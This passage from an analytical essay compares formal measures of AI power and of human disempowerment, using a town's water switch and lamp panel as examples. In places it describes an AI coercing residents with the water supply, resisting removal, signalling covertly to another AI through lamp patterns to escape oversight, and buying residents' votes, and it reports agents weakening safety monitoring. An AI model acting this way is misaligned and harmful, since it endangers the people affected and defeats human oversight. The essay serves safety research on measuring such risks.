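We usually do have some information, because people design AI systems for particular purposes. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) criticises theorems about power-seeking for assuming almost nothing about the designers. We want to know what an AI is likely to do given the choices its designers will actually make. If training gives an AI goals that concern people's welfare, even in a distorted form, its favourite outcome is much more likely to involve the water than a random draw would suggest.

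An AI that doesn't care about water might also want the switch. People would give up a great deal to keep their water safe, so the AI could use the switch to threaten anyone who tried to stop it from doing something else. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. To predict this, we need to know what the ramps do for each team, which we can't learn by counting the positions the ramps can be in.

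An agent may not choose the position that offers more power. Suppose a job-seeker can go straight to an office with two jobs, or take a longer route to an agency that offers the same two jobs and a third. In an environment with this structure, Turner and colleagues calculate a POWER of 3/4 for the agency and 2/3 for the office. Yet the longer route is best for only one third of goals, because an agent that wants either of the first two jobs can get it sooner at the office.

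An agent may also want power but be unwilling to do what is needed to get it. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught. In a later essay, Carlsmith says that his earlier work left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". He compares an AI deciding whether to seek power with an employee deciding whether to steal $10 million from her company. The employee has to consider how much she wants the money, what she thinks of lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught and how happy she is in her present job. A measure of power can help us estimate how much the AI would value having power, but it is little help with the other considerations.

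Most of these complications matter less if an AI could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a method that avoided whatever it disliked doing. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Both kinds of measure would give near-absolute power a very high score. The difference between them matters more when an AI has to choose between partial forms of control, like the panel and the switch.

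### Judging how dangerous an AI's position is

To judge how dangerous an AI's position is, we have to measure the effects of its choices by the goals of the people they affect. For the resident who wants safe water, the panel has stakes of 0 and the switch has stakes of 9. An AI at the switch poses the same potential danger whether it never thinks about water or is obsessed with it, though the obsessed AI may be more likely to cause harm.

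People disagree about many goals, and their goals are hard to put on a common scale. This matters less for the gravest dangers, because poisoned water would interfere with nearly anything the residents might want to do. A short list of widely shared goals is enough to rank the switch above the panel, though it might not be enough to tell whether controlling the buses is more dangerous than controlling the schools.

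How dangerous the switch is also depends on whether people can regain control of it. Suppose the AI makes the water unsafe tomorrow and the residents regain control after two days. They lose 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 instead of 9. If the AI can lock them out of the control room for good, the stakes are 9. Empowerment measured one day ahead is one bit in both cases. Measured three days ahead, it is zero if the residents can restore the water and one bit if they can't, so it distinguishes the two cases when the horizon is suitable.

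Carlsmith makes a similar distinction with an AI that runs an electrical grid. The designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. Carlsmith calls this potentially quite harmful but much less dangerous than an AI that hacks into other computers for extra computing power or resists efforts to remove it from the grid. The grid AI already has a lot of power over the town it cuts off, but it isn't trying to gain more or keep what it has. An assessment of danger should therefore consider both what an AI controls now and what that control would let it acquire.

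Neither an AI's empowerment nor its POWER measures how much power anyone else has lost. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any power. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power must at least partly reduce another's. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

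Thorstad argues that this gap weakens attempts to use the theorems as evidence of catastrophe. An AI that wanted to be shut down, for example, could gain POWER by shutting itself down, without threatening anyone. To show that people would be worse off, someone has to say what the AI wants and what it would do to get it.

Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. People are *dominated* if AI systems have illegitimate power over them, *incapacitated* if they can no longer build flourishing lives, and *disenfranchised* if they can no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. An AI that seized the water switch and always kept the water safe would still dominate the residents, because their health would depend on its goodwill. The stakes of the switch reflect that dependence, but not whether the AI's power is legitimate.

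### The single-minded machine

Averaging over goals might underrate a machine that is extremely good at only one thing. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it is superhuman at that but would be hopeless at anything else. Its average success across all goals would be low, but most people would call it powerful.

Standard POWER avoids this problem because it measures what an ideal agent could achieve from the machine's position. The factories and money the machine controls would help with many other goals, so the machine's score would be high. Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the machine wants.

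The objection does succeed against the variant of POWER that uses only the policies an agent knows. In an example with five possible final states and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues start with an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, which scores 1/2. The score rises to 3/4 once the agent can reach whichever of three states it prefers, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. But a machine that does the same thing whatever its goal also scores 1/2, so the variant gives the superhuman paperclip maker the same score as an agent acting at random.

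Bostrom's definition suggests why we would still call this machine powerful, since it mentions a wide range of *situations* as well as goals. The machine has only one goal, but it could keep making paperclips even if people cut off its electricity or locked its warehouse. How dangerous it is depends on how far it can override what people want, and what would happen to them if it did.

The difference between the best and worst outcomes within the machine's reach can also be zero when the machine is dangerous. A device that can only poison the water has one reachable outcome, so its best and worst outcomes are the same. We have to compare the town with and without the device to detect the danger. A safety team would need to know about it whether we call it power or just a hazard, like a leaking chemical tank.

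### The best case for bits

The best argument for using bits to judge danger is that a measure that ignores value can't be skewed by wrong assumptions about it. Suppose a safety team assumes that every lamp pattern is harmless. Their value-based measure gives the panel zero stakes, so they don't monitor it. But an AI that isn't supposed to contact other systems could use the lamps to send one of 1,024 messages each evening to another AI watching from across the square. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include gaining unauthorised channels of influence and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. Ten bits of control over something visible from outside would give the team a reason to look more closely, even though nobody thought the lamps were dangerous.

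This argument is strongest when the safety team knows little about how an AI might cause harm, or when the AI could influence the team's list of goals. But a measure without a theory of value can also miss dangers that everyone recognises. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A measure that counts bits would score control over whether a monitor is on or off as at most one bit.

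An alarm set to go off at five bits would go off for the lamp panel but not for the monitor. Looking further ahead might help, because an unmonitored AI may be able to do things that people would otherwise have stopped, but it wouldn't help if the monitor only kept records. A high score in bits is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low score isn't evidence that a position is safe.

### Judging how much control people keep

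To know how much control people keep, we have to look at their own choices and goals. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people influence large institutions both through deliberate acts, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike, and simply because the institutions need them. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to look after them, even when nobody is protesting. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on work, that reason would weaken.

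Suppose the town's water company needs local workers and keeps the water safe partly so that they don't strike. The company then replaces them with AI systems. The residents can still work elsewhere, stay at home or march through the square, and each choice leads to a visibly different state of the town. Their empowerment might hardly change, but a strike would no longer affect the water. A measure based on the residents' goals would register the loss if it included the company's response to strikes.

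Counting bits person by person can even record a serious loss of control as a gain. Suppose 1,001 residents decide by majority vote whether their water is safe. If we treat everyone else's vote as a coin toss, one resident's vote decides the result about 2.5 percent of the time and gives them less than 0.0005 bits of control. An AI system then offers each resident control of a decorative lamp at home in exchange for their vote. If they all accept, they lose any say over their water, but each gains almost a full bit and the total rises by about 1,000 bits.

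Counting goals person by person doesn't fully solve this problem, because each resident's vote made little difference to whether the water was safe. We also have to ask what the residents could do together. Before the trade, they could guarantee safe water as a group, but afterwards the AI decides. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence across whole societies, so it makes sense to measure the control of groups as well as individuals.

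A loss of control can be hard to notice when people are prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a future in which people keep considerable wealth but their share of economic influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even their basic needs. An AI that took over the switch and always kept the water safe would cause no absolute disempowerment. A resident who wanted safe water would have an optimal value of 10 before and after the takeover, but the stakes of the residents' own decisions about the water would fall from 9 to zero.

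A measure based only on whether people can get safe water would therefore miss the loss. It would detect the loss if it also included other goals that the residents might form but the AI wouldn't let them pursue, such as adding fluoride or switching to a different reservoir. For this purpose, we need a range of goals as well as a judgement of their importance.

### Can one measure serve all three purposes?

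The three purposes call for different choices of whose actions and whose goals to consider.

| Purpose | Whose choices? | Whose goals? | Which device ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what an AI would seek | The AI's | The AI's | The panel, if we know nothing about its goals |
| Judge how dangerous its position is | The AI's | The people affected | The switch |
| Judge how much control people keep | The people's | Their own, including goals they may form | The switch |

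No single score can rank the panel first for one purpose and the switch first for another. A value-based formula can serve all three purposes if we change its inputs each time, but the results are separate measurements. For example, we can't infer the danger posed by an AI at the switch from its POWER over its own goals, however accurately we calculate it. With empowerment, we can choose whose actions to count, but the measure doesn't account for anyone's goals, so it ranks the panel first in every row.

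We can combine the first two measurements to estimate expected harm. If we know nothing about the AI's goals, there is a 1 in 1,026 chance that its favourite outcome is unsafe water. Multiplying this by the residents' loss of 9 gives an expected loss of about 0.009. None of the lamp patterns harms them, assuming nobody uses the lamps for signalling. The AI will almost certainly choose the panel, but all the expected harm comes from the small chance that it chooses the switch.

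Even a measure that suits its purpose may be unsafe as an objective for an AI to maximise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power would be safe objectives.
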